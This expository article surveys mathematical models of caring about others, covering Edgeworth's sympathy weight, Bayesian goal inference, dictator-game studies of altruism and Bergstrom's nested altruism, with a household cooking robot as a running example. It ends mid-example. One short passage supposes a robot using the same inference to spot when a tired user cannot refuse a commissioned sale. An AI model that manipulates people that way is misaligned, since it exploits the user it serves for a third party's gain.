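# Computational formalizations of caring about other agents' goals and wellbeing

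## What it means to write care into an objective

Economists, cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers have each tried to define mathematically what it means for one agent to care about another. An agent is anything that chooses between actions: a person, a firm, a program, a robot. Its objective is the quantity its choices are meant to maximize. Writing care into an objective means making that quantity depend on how things go for someone else. As early as 1881, the Irish economist Francis Edgeworth put a "coefficient of effective sympathy" into an equation in *Mathematical Psychics*. Researchers have since used later versions of the idea to explain how people divide money, to train groups of learning programs to cooperate, and to build machines that help.

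Suppose a designer wants a household robot to care about a woman who has come home from a long shift. At nine in the evening, she puts a pan on the stove, gets two eggs out of the fridge and leans on the counter. Her son is asleep in the next room. This scene is only somewhat ahead of current products. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a claim by the Californian company Figure that its humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, on jobs such as folding towels and making beds.

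The instruction "care about this person" leaves the designer four things to settle, one of which is whose interests count. The woman's do, but running the blender would wake her son, and it is unclear whether the objective should include his too.

Another choice is which aspect of the person the objective should count, and the robot will act differently in the same situation depending on the answer. It could be her payoff, meaning the food she gets and the effort she is spared that evening. It could be her goal, so if she wants a soufflé, the robot should help with a soufflé even though toast would be quicker. It could be her range of options, in which case the robot clears the counter and keeps every dish possible without guessing which she will pick. Or it could be her physical and mental state, in which case the best move may be to suggest that she sit down.

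The robot also needs a way to measure wellbeing. Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would continually record the intensity of a person's pleasure, so that the area under the curve gave her happiness over any period. The robot has a camera, a microphone and perhaps a star rating on her phone. Each of these supplies a proxy, a measurable quantity that an agent optimizes in place of what its designer wants. Goodhart failure occurs when a proxy stops tracking what it stood for because an agent is optimizing it.

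Finally, the designer has to decide how much weight to give care relative to the robot's other goals, such as doing the laundry, saving battery and keeping the flat quiet.

### States, rewards and noisy choices

A state describes the relevant details of the situation at one moment, such as where the eggs are, whether the burner is on, and how much charge the robot has left. In each state the agent takes an action, and the action and chance together determine the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, sometimes by assigning probabilities to the actions. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step and learns to accumulate.

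Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the agent maximizes

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away is worth 7.29 now; with γ = 0.5, it is worth 1.25. The choice of γ therefore affects how much the robot cares about her later wellbeing. If it keeps her up until midnight over an excellent soufflé, the harm comes the next morning, and a robot with a low γ will give that harm little weight. The value of an action is the discounted total reward that the agent can expect after taking it. Economists more often work with a utility function, which ranks whole outcomes by how good they are for one agent, or how good that agent considers them.

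People don't always take the best action, least of all after a long shift. The usual model is the noisily rational agent (also called Boltzmann-rational), which chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliably the agent chooses the better action. If two actions are worth 3 and 1, the agent takes the better one 88% of the time at β = 1, 73% at β = 0.5, and 50% at β = 0.

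An observer can run this model backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, infer an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its actions sensible, and they do it with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last factor is the prior, which is what the observer believed before watching. In one of their examples, a cook is sent to fetch two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. Fetching them therefore leaves our robot's belief unchanged, say at even odds. Then the cook separates the yolks from the whites. Suppose that separating is worth 3 and whisking the eggs whole is worth 1 if she wants a soufflé, and the reverse if she wants a frittata. With β = 1, the probability of soufflé rises to 88%. If the robot treats her as tired and sets β at 0.5, the probability rises to only 73%. If it keeps β at 1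 but knows that she makes frittata on four such evenings out of five, it should end at about 65%.

There is some evidence that people reason in roughly this way. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues compared their models with the judgments of 16 people, who watched circles move through mazes and rated which of three marked goals each was heading for. An inverse planner that allowed goals to change along the way matched the ratings best, though the mazes were much simpler than a kitchen.

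The remaining tool measures uncertainty in bits. This amount is called entropy and equals −Σ p log₂ p, so two equally likely dishes give one bit and four give two. At 88 to 12, the robot has about 0.53 bits of uncertainty left. Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Here, the mutual information between the dish and her choice to separate or whisk is about 0.47 bits.

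A robot can use the same calculation to choose its questions. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a robot that watches a person cook and picks the question with the largest expected drop in entropy. For example, "Warm or chilled?" is a good question if the candidates are oatmeal and a parfait. The robot asks only when its uncertainty exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which someone had to set by deciding how much the cook's patience matters. The penalty is highest just after a question and falls with time.

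Mutual information can also measure how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If she presses each of two buttons on a stove equally often, and each reliably produces a different result, her action shares one bit of information with the state that follows. If the stove is broken and neither button does anything, her action shares no information with that state.

### Own payoff plus *w* times the other's

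The simplest formula for care adds a second term to the agent's objective:

U(robot) = R(robot) + *w* × R(cook)

Here *w* is how much another agent's payoff counts in an agent's objective, relative to its own payoff. The robot's own payoff comes from whatever else the designer built in, such as saving charge or finishing the laundry. Suppose that chopping the onions gives the robot a payoff of −2 and the woman a payoff of 5. Taking over the whole dinner gives the robot −8 and the woman 10. Hiding her knife gives the robot −1 and the woman −4. Doing nothing gives both zero.

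| *w* | Chop onions | Take over dinner | Hide the knife | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −4.5 | −13 | 1 | Hides the knife |
| 0 | −2 | −8 | −1 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | −3 | Chops onions |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | Chops onions |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | −9 | Takes over dinner |

At *w* = 0 the robot gives her gains and losses no weight, though it could still help her by accident or for pay. Values between 0 and 1 fall in what Edgeworth called an "intermediate temperate region" between egoism and utilitarianism, where a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction". At exactly 1 the robot maximizes the plain sum of the two payoffs. Above 1 it weights her payoff more than its own, and past 1.2 in this example it takes over dinner, even though their combined gain is then 2 instead of the 3 they would get if it chopped onions. Below 0 the formula describes spite, which *Towards a Theory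 of AI Personhood* (2025) defines as a desire for others to be worse off.

When an agent cares about more than one other agent, the formula needs a rule for dividing the weight among them. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) gives each agent one altruism level and applies it to the average reward of the others. So if there is one other agent and a second joins, the weight on the first halves. Each agent's altruism level also stays the same whoever the others are. Edgeworth thought the weight would shrink with "social distance", which is probably closer to how most people behave, but requires someone to specify the distances.

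Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check which version of the formula is in use. *w* can stand freely beside the agent's own payoff, as above, or the two weights can be forced to sum to one:

U = (1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fits both kinds of weight to people's choices. In the tied version, more concern for the other always means less for oneself, so it can't describe a person who cares a great deal about both, or hardly about either. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tied weight between 0 and 1 to model the choices that language models make in money games. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) puts a separate weight on each payoff. A tied weight *a* converts to *w* = *a*/(1 − *a*). An *a* of 0.5 means equal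 concern, while a *w* of 0.5 means that the other counts half as much as oneself. An *a* of 1 removes the agent's own payoff altogether, which no finite *w* can do.

If an agent always picks the best action and gives its own payoff a positive weight, only the ratio of the two weights affects its choices. An observer therefore couldn't tell from those choices whether it cares a lot or a little about both payoffs. Scaling up both weights does change how a noisily rational agent behaves, because larger differences in value make its choices more consistent.

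A harder problem is that the sum needs a common unit. Multiplying R(cook) by ten doesn't change how she ranks dinners, but a *w* of 0.1 then has the same effect as a *w* of 1 had before. Edgeworth took it as an axiom that the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice is equal for everyone, and he conceded that no one should expect a proof. Modern versions mostly avoid the question by counting money or points in a game, which makes the sum possible to calculate but leaves open whether a point matters equally to both players.

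### Predicting someone and valuing what happens to them

Bayes' rule gives the robot a probability for each dish the woman might want, and *w* sets how much her getting it counts in the robot's objective. The inference can be perfect while *w* is zero or negative. If the robot's maker earned a commission on delivered meals, for example, the robot could use the same camera and the same calculation to learn exactly when she is too tired to turn down an offer.

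Researchers who want machines to model people's minds generally admit that this ability can be used to manipulate people as well as to help them. The ability, called theory of mind, is an agent's model of what another agent believes, wants and will do. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* credits it with making AI agents more capable of satisfying human goals, and also lists manipulation and deception among the abilities that depend on it. *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024) proposes training a model to simulate other people's thoughts for the sake of empathy, and grants that manipulators could misuse the result. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) calls any agent with beliefs about another's mental state "capable of empathy" in a technical sense, which would include a skilled con artist. It also acknowledges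 that adversarial agents may benefit from detailed models of others.

Behaviour alone may not reveal an agent's motives because, as Villin and Dimitrakakis point out, the same act can come from a desire to help, harm or manipulate. They prove that an observer can recover what each agent wants for itself, up to a constant, by watching it in two groups that differ enough in how they change the consequences of its actions. Not knowing the agents' levels of altruism beforehand adds no further ambiguity. The proof assumes that the agents already know one another's preferences, which is more realistic for a family than for a new robot.

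An agent that values another's goals can still fail to help if it predicts them poorly. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a cooking trial, with one of the researchers as the human partner, in which a robot acted on early and uncertain guesses about the recipe. It poured tomato into the pan instead of the blender, added lettuce that nobody needed, and took ten extra steps. A larger *w* would not have helped it. Even with accurate prediction and a positive weight, an agent is not compassionate unless it notices another's suffering and is moved to relieve it for the other's sake.

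Most formal proposals differ first in whether they weight the other person's payoffs, infer that person's goals or enlarge that person's options. For example, a robot helping a woman cook dinner could take any of these approaches. If it weights payoffs, it chops the onions when the effort this saves her is worth the battery charge it uses. If it infers goals, it works out that she is making a soufflé and fetches the whisk. If it enlarges options, it clears the counter, heats the oven in case she wants it, and leaves the dinner to her.

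## How people weigh another's gain against their own

A robot's designer has to pick the weight *w* on the other's payoff, but for people, researchers can estimate *w* from behaviour. They give a person many choices between money for themselves and money for a stranger, then find the weight that best fits those choices. They usually use a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how two people share some money.

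Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, ran a modified dictator game with 51 men from around the California Institute of Technology. Each man lay in a brain scanner and made 180 choices that affected himself and another man elsewhere in the building. On each trial he saw an offer between $10 and $100 for each of them, and had four seconds to accept it or take $50 each instead. Every offer put one of them above $50 and the other below, so every choice was either generous or selfish. The researchers paid out one randomly chosen trial at the end.

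### A noisy sum that builds up to a choice

In the model, the value of an offer is a weighted sum of what each man would gain or lose compared with $50:

V = *w*(self) × (own money − 50) + *w*(other) × (other's money − 50)

If V is above zero, accepting is the better choice for someone with those weights. But the man doesn't read V off directly. At each moment he gets a noisy reading of it and adds that to a running total, which starts at zero:

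total now = total a moment ago + V + noise

The chooser accepts when the total evidence reaches an upper threshold and refuses when it reaches a lower one. Both thresholds move towards zero over time, so the choice requires less evidence the longer it takes. Psychologists call this a drift diffusion model, which they had already used for perceptual judgments and for choices that affect only the chooser.

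The average fitted weights were 0.006 for the man's own money and 0.001 for the stranger's. Their ratio is more useful than their absolute size, which depends on the researchers' choice to fix the noise at 0.1. By that ratio, a dollar for the stranger counted about a sixth as much as a dollar for oneself, so *w* was roughly 0.17. The men varied a lot, with weights on the stranger's money ranging from −0.003 (spiteful) to 0.009.

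Suppose an offer gives the man $40 and the stranger $90. With the average weights, V = 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 40 = −0.02, so he does better by refusing. The noise may still carry him to the upper threshold first. If the thresholds stayed where they started, his chance of accepting would be

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)), with β = 2 × threshold / noise²

This is the same noisily rational rule, applied to two options. With the average starting threshold of 0.23, β is 46 and he accepts about 28% of the time. Because the thresholds actually fall, he would make somewhat more mistakes than that.

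Hutcherson and colleagues fitted each man's model to half of his choices and used it to predict the other half. Predicted and actual generosity correlated at 0.94 across the men. The model did worse on offers where the man would get less than $50, and it improved when the researchers let the weights depend on whether he or the other person would get more.

The model also accounts for the longer time that generous choices took, 2.30 seconds on average compared with 2.13 for selfish ones. A man who gives the stranger little weight finds the generous option only slightly better, if at all, and close calls take longer. The model produces this delay without assuming that people need time to overcome a selfish impulse.

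### Generous choices that may be mistakes

The men chose generously on 21% of trials. Using each man's fitted weights, the researchers estimated that 49% of generous choices were mistakes, meaning that he had picked the option that was worse by his own standards, compared with 10% of selfish choices.

The imbalance can arise even if people are equally likely to err whichever option is better. If the selfish option really is better for a man on 90 offers out of 100, and he errs on one in ten offers of each kind, he makes 9 generous choices by mistake and 9 on purpose. Half of his generous choices are therefore mistakes, compared with only 1 of his 82 selfish choices.

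The experiment included a check on whether generous choices were mistakes. After each choice, a computer carried it out with 60% probability and otherwise imposed the option the man had turned down. Someone who was generous by accident should be relieved when the computer reverses his choice. The researchers looked at a brain region that responds to how good an outcome is. Its response to a reversal, relative to having the choice carried out, was higher after generous choices than after selfish ones. This difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classed as mistakes (a correlation of 0.43). The analysis controlled for the amounts of money. However, a man who gave deliberately, though reluctantly, might also be relieved by a reversal, so the scan can't show whether he made a mistake.

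I would be careful with the 49% figure, because whether a choice counts as a mistake also depends on what the formula contains. A man who dislikes unequal splits might turn down $60 for himself and $40 for the stranger in favour of $50 each. With the average weights and no term for fairness, V is +0.05, so the model would class his refusal as a generous error. *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations* (2018) adds a third weight, on the gap between the two payoffs, so its model could class such a refusal as deliberate.

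A single generous act is weak evidence that someone cares, particularly if that person is usually selfish. A long run of choices is much better evidence, but even a change in someone's overall generosity may have nothing to do with care. In the simulations, lowering the thresholds made people more generous with both weights held fixed, because they made more errors. So people who give more when an experimenter hurries them aren't necessarily kinder by instinct. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (2026), a study of electrical brain stimulation, addresses this problem by comparing two kinds of model. In one, choices become more or less consistent. In the other, people also start to value the total payoff.

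### Paying to spare a stranger noise

Outside the laboratory, people often give up one kind of good so that someone else can have a different kind. In *Computational and Neurobiological Substrates of Cost-Benefit Integration in Altruistic Helping Decision* (2021), Hu, Hu and colleagues asked students to pay to spare a stranger 30 seconds of unpleasant noise, and analysed the choices of 33 of them. Each student first rated a range of noises, from which the researchers picked ten levels, evenly spaced on that student's scale of unpleasantness. They told the students that the stranger found each level exactly as unpleasant as they did, which avoids Edgeworth's problem of finding a common unit for pleasure and pain only by asking the students to assume one.

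The researchers compared 15 formulas. The best was

U = −*k* × Nᵃ − (1 − *k*) × M

where N is the noise level the stranger hears and M is what the student pays in yuan. Helping makes N zero and refusing makes M zero. A student therefore helps whenever the price is below *k*/(1 − *k*) × Nᵃ. With *k* = 0.1 and *a* = 2, the most a student would pay is 1 yuan to remove level 3, 4 yuan for level 6 and 9 yuan for level 9. With the same *k* and *a* = 1, those prices drop to about 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Two students can have identical weights on the stranger and still differ ninefold in what they will pay, so *k* means little without the exponent beside it.

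There is fairly good evidence that the formula needs a curve somewhere. Formulas that curved the stranger's benefit predicted about 84% of the choices the researchers had held back, compared with 81% for straight-line formulas. It is less certain which term should be curved, because curving the student's own cost predicted the choices just as well. A separate comparison that penalizes complexity favored curving the benefit, giving that formula a 71% probability of being the most common among the students.

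Students with a higher *k* also tended to score higher on an empathy questionnaire. The correlation in this small sample was 0.38, so empathy accounts for about 14% of the variation in *k*. By contrast, *Why people hesitate to help* concludes that differences in how readily people help seem to come mainly from outside the empathic process.

### Several motives behind one act

In *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) designed a task to separate motives that usually lead to the same choice. 157 students saw how one player had divided 100 tokens with another, often very unequally, such as 88 to 12. Each student had 50 tokens and could spend some to raise the other player's share or to reduce the divider's. Across 100 combinations of inequality, price and effect, the students accepted 25% of the offers to help and 18% of the offers to punish.

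The formula that fitted best contained self-interest and seven other motives. Students disliked having less than others, having more than others, and seeing a gap between the divider and the victim. They also cared about the two players' total, and were either keen or reluctant to see the victim end up ahead. The last two motives applied when stepping in was expensive. Some students then behaved as if the inequality they would leave by not stepping in was small, and some behaved as if paying a lot must have fixed it.

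Some of these motives have nothing to do with the victim. A student with 50 tokens is 38 behind a divider with 88. If she spends 10 tokens to take 15 from him, she is only 33 behind. If she strongly dislikes having less than others, she may think that is worth the 10 tokens, even if she gives the victim no thought. The same dislike would discourage her from helping the victim, since paying to help would leave her further behind the divider.

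The students fell into three groups. About 35% stepped in often, especially when the inequality was large and the price low, and 18% mostly helped, whatever the inequality or the cost. The remaining 47% rarely did anything unless it was nearly free. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* also reports an online repeat with 1,258 students from more than 60 countries. The full formula again fitted best overall, but a simpler one was better for 39% of the participants, who chose at random or by a single feature such as the price. The researchers attribute this to inattention, and these participants did worse on attention checks. However, 72 of them always helped and never punished, which is also a sensible way to behave.

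Motives can also depend on how an outcome comes about. *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior* (Lugrin, Hu and Ruff, 2025) compared two situations with the same outcomes. In one, a player could take a bonus by destroying another player's points. In the other, a lottery had already destroyed the points, and the player could take the bonus or give it up to restore them. Taking the bonus left the other player with nothing in both situations, but people judged destroying the points less appropriate than failing to restore them. A formula that contains only the two players' payoffs can't represent that difference.

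The judges rated generous acts 0.82 for appropriateness on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and selfish acts 0.26, and they largely agreed with one another. When 70 other people made the choice with real money at stake, they gave up the bonus only 33% of the time, though some never gave it up and others always did. Across experiments with 575 participants in all, Lugrin and colleagues found some people who were always selfish, some who were selfish when generosity was expensive, some who maximized the total, and some who put avoiding harm first. If the bonus is 10 points and the victim stands to lose 40, someone who maximizes the total and someone who avoids harm will both refuse it. If the bonus is 50, the person who maximizes the total will take it, while the person who avoids harm will still refuse.

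Everyday help is harder to put numbers on. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, wrote 100 short scenes, mostly about strangers. In one, a shopper keeps jumping for a can of tomato paste on a high shelf. They asked 215 people how likely they would be to help, and had 140 of them rate the scenes for such things as effort, guilt and the chance of a returned favour. The ratings reduced to two factors, benefit and cost, and the researchers predicted the answers with

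U(help) = (1 − *c*) × benefit − *c* × cost + *b*

Here *c* is how much a person attends to cost, and *b* is a general readiness to help that doesn't depend on the scene. People with a higher *b* scored higher on questionnaires measuring agreeableness and empathy. However, the benefit factor includes what the helper gets out of helping, so someone who mainly wants to feel good could also put a large weight on benefit. The participants also said they would help 72% of the time, but they gave up nothing by saying so.

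### Working out how to help

In all of these experiments, the researchers told people exactly how they could help. In *Deciding how to help*, Gureckis discusses a well-known experiment in which a toddler watches an adult with an armful of books bump into a closed cabinet. To help, the child has to see that something is wrong, guess that the adult wants to put the books inside, and choose a useful action, such as opening the door, taking some of the books, or fetching another adult. Gureckis discusses the psychologists Bridgers and Gweon's point that a child can want to help but fail because it can't work out how. He also suggests that deciding whether to help and how to help may be a single planning problem, in which the planner's utility includes the other person's.

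Osborn Popp and Gureckis, in *Moment-to-moment decisions of when and how to help another person*, studied both questions with an online video game. They paired up 628 people, and in each pair a red farmer and a purple farmer took turns collecting vegetables and carrying them to a barn. Each player's score was the number of vegetables of their own colour in the barn multiplied by their remaining energy, which walking used up. Players could pick up vegetables of either colour, and the instructions never mentioned helping.

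Suppose each farmer will finish with 4 vegetables and 60 units of energy, for a score of 240. The red farmer could fetch a purple turnip by making a detour that uses 5 units of energy and lowers his score by 20 points. If that saves the purple farmer a walk of 10 units, it adds 40 points to her score, and a red farmer with a *w* above 0.5 should do it. If she was going to pass within a step of the turnip anyway, it saves her one unit, or 4 points, and he would need a *w* above 5 to justify the detour.

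In the real games, helping lowered the helper's score by about 6 points per game and raised the partner's by about 30. People helped more when they had the bigger backpack, when the partner's nearest vegetable was close by, and when the colours grew mixed together instead of in separate patches. They were also more likely to help if their partner had helped on the previous turn. Simulated players who always walked to the nearest vegetable showed no comparable difference, so this reciprocity probably wasn't a by-product of the layout.

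Several predictions failed. People helped no more when walking carried a low penalty throughout the game than when it carried a high one, and being able to see the partner's score made no difference. In the preregistered tests, only the prediction about backpacks succeeded, and the data violated one of that test's assumptions.

Osborn Popp and Gureckis describe all the help in the game as genuine, since nobody was paid for vegetables of the other player's colour. I'm less sure. A round ended only when every vegetable was in the barn, and passing a turn used 5 units of energy. Once a player's own vegetables were gone, walking three steps to one of the partner's could use less energy than passing, and it ended the round sooner. The researchers themselves mention wanting to finish as a possible motive.

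People may also put less thought into helping others than into their own affairs. *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality* (2026) reports that participants learned more slowly from outcomes when the rewards went to someone else, and were worse at applying what they had learned in one situation to another. The gap was smaller in people who scored as more prosocial on a questionnaire. An experimenter who saw only the poorer choices could mistake a lack of planning for a low weight on the other person's gain.

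### What a fitted weight measures

A fitted *w* describes someone's choices in one task and can change with the task. In *Social redistribution of pain and money*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2015) had people share out painful stimuli as well as cash, and found them more altruistic with pain. The weight can also depend on who the other person is. *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action* fits six sets of weights to each participant, one for every combination of how deserving and how needy the recipient seems. There may be no single number for how much a person cares about others. If a designer gave a household robot the one-sixth weight from the Caltech men, the robot would be using a value based on how they treated a stranger over sums of up to $100.

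We also can't tell from the weight why someone gives. *Social discounting of pain* lists several reasons a person might spare another pain, including discomfort at having to watch it and guilt about causing it, but it defines altruism only by what people choose. Someone who can't bear to watch and someone who wants the stranger to be well could make the same 180 choices and end up with the same *w*. Letting them look away might distinguish the two, but none of the games here offered that option.

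## What happens when each person's happiness depends on the other's

In a dictator game, only the chooser's care for the stranger enters the calculation. In a marriage or a friendship, people usually care about each other, which is harder to formalize. If Romeo's happiness includes Juliet's and hers includes his, nobody can work out either one first.

In *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), the economist Ted Bergstrom posed a puzzle about two people whose happiness depends on each other's. His Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and they wear flimsy clothing over "abdominal hedonimeters". A hedonimeter is an instrument Edgeworth imagined for recording pleasure, so each can presumably see how happy the other is.

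Suppose Romeo's plate of spaghetti gives him 10 units of pleasure and Juliet's gives her 2. These are their private values, v₁ and v₂. Each person's total happiness, V, also includes a share of the other's total:

V₁ = v₁ + *a*V₂

V₂ = v₂ + *b*V₁

Here *a* is the weight Romeo puts on Juliet's happiness and *b* is the weight she puts on his. This is nested altruism, which means caring about another person's total happiness, including the part that comes from that person's own caring.

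Putting the second equation into the first gives V₁ = v₁ + *a*(v₂ + *b*V₁). Collecting the V₁ terms, and doing the same for Juliet, gives

V₁ = (v₁ + *a*v₂) / (1 − *ab*)

V₂ = (v₂ + *b*v₁) / (1 − *ab*)

With *a* = *b* = 0.5, Romeo's total is 14.67 and Juliet's is 9.33. They would also approach these totals by watching each other's hedonimeters. They start at 10 and 2. Romeo sees her 2 and rises to 11, while Juliet sees his 10 and rises to 7. Next they reach 13.5 and 7.5, then 13.75 and 8.75, and so on. Each time an effect passes from his happiness to hers and back, it is multiplied by *ab*, or 0.25, so the changes shrink towards zero.

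But nesting doesn't change what Romeo chooses. Dividing by 1 − *ab* only rescales his total, so he still ranks dinners by v₁ + *a*v₂, which is the plain weighted formula with *w* = *a*. An experimenter who fits *w* to his choices therefore can't tell whether he cares about Juliet's pleasure in her food or about her happiness as a whole. The one difference is that a noisily rational Romeo would choose a little more consistently, because his values are now a third larger.

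### Too much love

The size of the totals depends heavily on the weights, even though the spaghetti stays the same:

| *a* = *b* | Romeo's total | Juliet's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 14.67 | 9.33 |
| 0.9 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| 1 | No solution | No solution |
| 1.5 | −10.4 | −13.6 |

When each person gives the other's happiness a weight of 1.5, the equations have a solution in which two people who enjoy their dinner and adore each other are both miserable. For one of them, the calculation is 10 + 1.5 × (−13.6) = −10.4. In *Paradox of love and how religion seems to avoid it*, Carreon-Jimenez, MacDonald and colleagues interpret the result literally, as an example of how great love can lead to tragic unhappiness.

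However, a better dinner should relieve real misery, and under this formula it makes both lovers worse off. Raising Romeo's private pleasure from 10 to 11 lowers his total to −11.2 and Juliet's to −14.8. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call this kind of solution "absurd" and cite an explanation by the economist David Pearce. In his example, both weights are 2. If Romeo loses one unit of pleasure, Juliet should lose two, then Romeo should lose another four, and the losses keep growing. No process of the lovers reacting to each other leads to the negative solution. With weights of 1.5 and starting totals of 10 and 2, their totals go to 13 and 17, then 35.5 and 21.5, and keep growing.

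So the formula describes a pair of people only if *ab* is below 1, though one of the weights can still be large. If Romeo gives Juliet's happiness a weight of 3 and she gives his a weight of 0.2, *ab* is 0.6, his total is 40 and hers is 10. Both would prefer Juliet to have most of the spaghetti.

Curved formulas can also fail by having more than one solution. Ray and Vohra give a case in which each person's happiness is the square root of the other's. The equations hold if both values are zero or both are one, so they don't determine whether the couple is happy or unhappy.

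### Three people or a crowd

With more people, the weights go into a table, or matrix, called A. The entry in Romeo's row and Juliet's column is his weight on her, and the diagonal contains zeros. If V and v now stand for the lists of everyone's total and private values,

V = v + AV, so V = (I − A)⁻¹v

where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, shows that well-behaved systems of this kind are the ones in which I − A has a dominant diagonal. The simplest way to meet the condition is for each person's weights on everyone else, ignoring minus signs, to add up to less than 1. A person whose weights add up to more can still pass if some choice of units for each person's happiness brings every row below the limit. That is how Romeo gets away with his 3.

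The third person also brings in a kind of concern that two people can't have. Suppose Ann puts 0.5 on Bea's total, Bea puts 0.5 on Cleo's, and Cleo cares only about herself. Then

V(Ann) = v(Ann) + 0.5v(Bea) + 0.25v(Cleo)

Cleo's pleasure now counts in Ann's objective, even if they have never met. If Ann can give Bea something worth 3 or Cleo something worth 8, she gets 1.5 from the first gift and 2 from the second, so she gives to Cleo. If she cared only about Bea's private value, she would give to Bea. *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) calls this indirect concern a "provocative trait" of such models. Dislikes are passed on too. If Bea's weight on Cleo were −0.5, Ann's weight on Cleo would be −0.25, even though Ann has no dislike of her own for Cleo.

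In a large group, the formula can fail even when affection is mild. Suppose everyone gives each other person's happiness a weight of 0.2 and has the same private value. In a group of five, each person's happiness is five times that value. With six people there is no solution, and with seven the result is minus five times the value. Carreon-Jimenez and colleagues note that the weight must stay below 1/(*n* − 1) for *n* people, and suggest concentrating on families and other small groups. They also propose that religious communities avoid the problem by directing their love to a divine being, who loves them back by a suitable amount.

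Simon and colleagues use the same structure for a more ordinary purpose. In their example, eight volunteers care about their group's success instead of about one another, and the group's success depends partly on how happy they are. This requires 16 weights, one in each direction between each volunteer and the group, instead of the 56 that eight people would need for one another. Each volunteer would privately prefer to do no promotion. But when the calculation includes how their happiness and the group's success affect each other, each prefers that everyone spend about 1% of their waking hours on promotion, or roughly an hour a week.

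### Spite and the limits of a deal

A negative weight represents spite. If Romeo and Juliet each put a weight of −0.5 on the other's happiness, his total is 12 and hers is −4. He is happier than his dinner alone would make him because she is miserable, and she is miserable partly because he is happy. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* extends Bergstrom's transition point to pairs who aren't altruistic, and the model breaks down for mutual hatred in much the same way. With −1.5 on each side, *ab* is again 2.25, and a better dinner would make Romeo less happy.

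In Ray and Vohra's "games of love and hate", each person's payoff depends on their own action and on the others' payoffs, but not directly on the others' actions. Ray and Vohra prove that if the payoffs have a single, stable solution, for the whole group and for any part of it, and change smoothly enough, then every equilibrium is Pareto optimal. In other words, when nobody can gain by changing only their own action, no other outcome would make one person happier without making another less happy. This is true even when some people are less happy because others are happier.

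For example, suppose that Romeo and Juliet each cook their own dinner and put a weight of −0.5 on the other's happiness. They can't both gain by agreeing to cook badly. If Juliet gave up 2 units of pleasure, Romeo would give up at most 1 in return, but she would need him to give up at least 4. So they both go on cooking well.

The theorem doesn't cover Romeo knocking Juliet's plate off the table, because that action changes her private value directly. It also doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both betray. Ray and Vohra show that writing that game in terms of payoffs alone requires giving up either the single stable solution or the smoothness. They don't claim that games of love and hate are common.

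### Private value or the whole of it

It might be simpler to leave nesting out if it creates loops and makes no difference to Romeo's choices. In *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, Bell and Keeney (2009) warn that people confuse their personal preferences with their altruistic ones. For example, a man might suggest a restaurant with mild food because his wife dislikes spice. If she then gives weight to his suggestion as his preference, her taste counts twice, once as hers and once as his. According to Simon and colleagues, Bell and Keeney conclude that an altruistic objective should include only private values, which avoids both the double counting and the endless loop.

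Simon and colleagues disagree. They regard a person's private value as only a proxy for that person's wellbeing, and they see no reason to restrict where the wellbeing comes from. They handle the loop by solving for two mutually consistent totals instead of following the reactions back and forth. In the general two-person case, this works near any solution where the effect of Juliet's happiness on Romeo's, multiplied by the effect of his on hers, isn't exactly 1. The calculation resolves the worry about infinity, but it doesn't settle whether Romeo's pleasure should count again because Juliet is glad of it.

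They also think that total wellbeing is easy enough to ask about. For example, an adviser could ask a husband whether he would give up two of his four hours of leisure this weekend to raise his wife's satisfaction from its lowest possible level to its highest. Total wellbeing may even be the easier quantity to measure, because if the wife were asked how her weekend was, she would probably include how her husband's went, and a hedonimeter would also have trouble separating the two.

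Fels and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations*, argue on moral grounds that altruists should count other generations' total welfare, including the part that comes from caring about others. In their view, a truly altruistic generation would let other generations judge their own welfare. If those generations care about others in turn, ignoring that concern neglects part of what matters to them.

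The choice also has practical consequences when the weights have to sum to one. Simon and colleagues take a couple choosing a restaurant, where *x* runs from no spice at 0 to the most at 1. He likes spice and gets √*x* from it. She doesn't, and gets 1 − *x*. Their totals are

V(him) = 0.2√*x* + 0.8V(her)

V(her) = 0.5(1 − *x*) + 0.5V(him)

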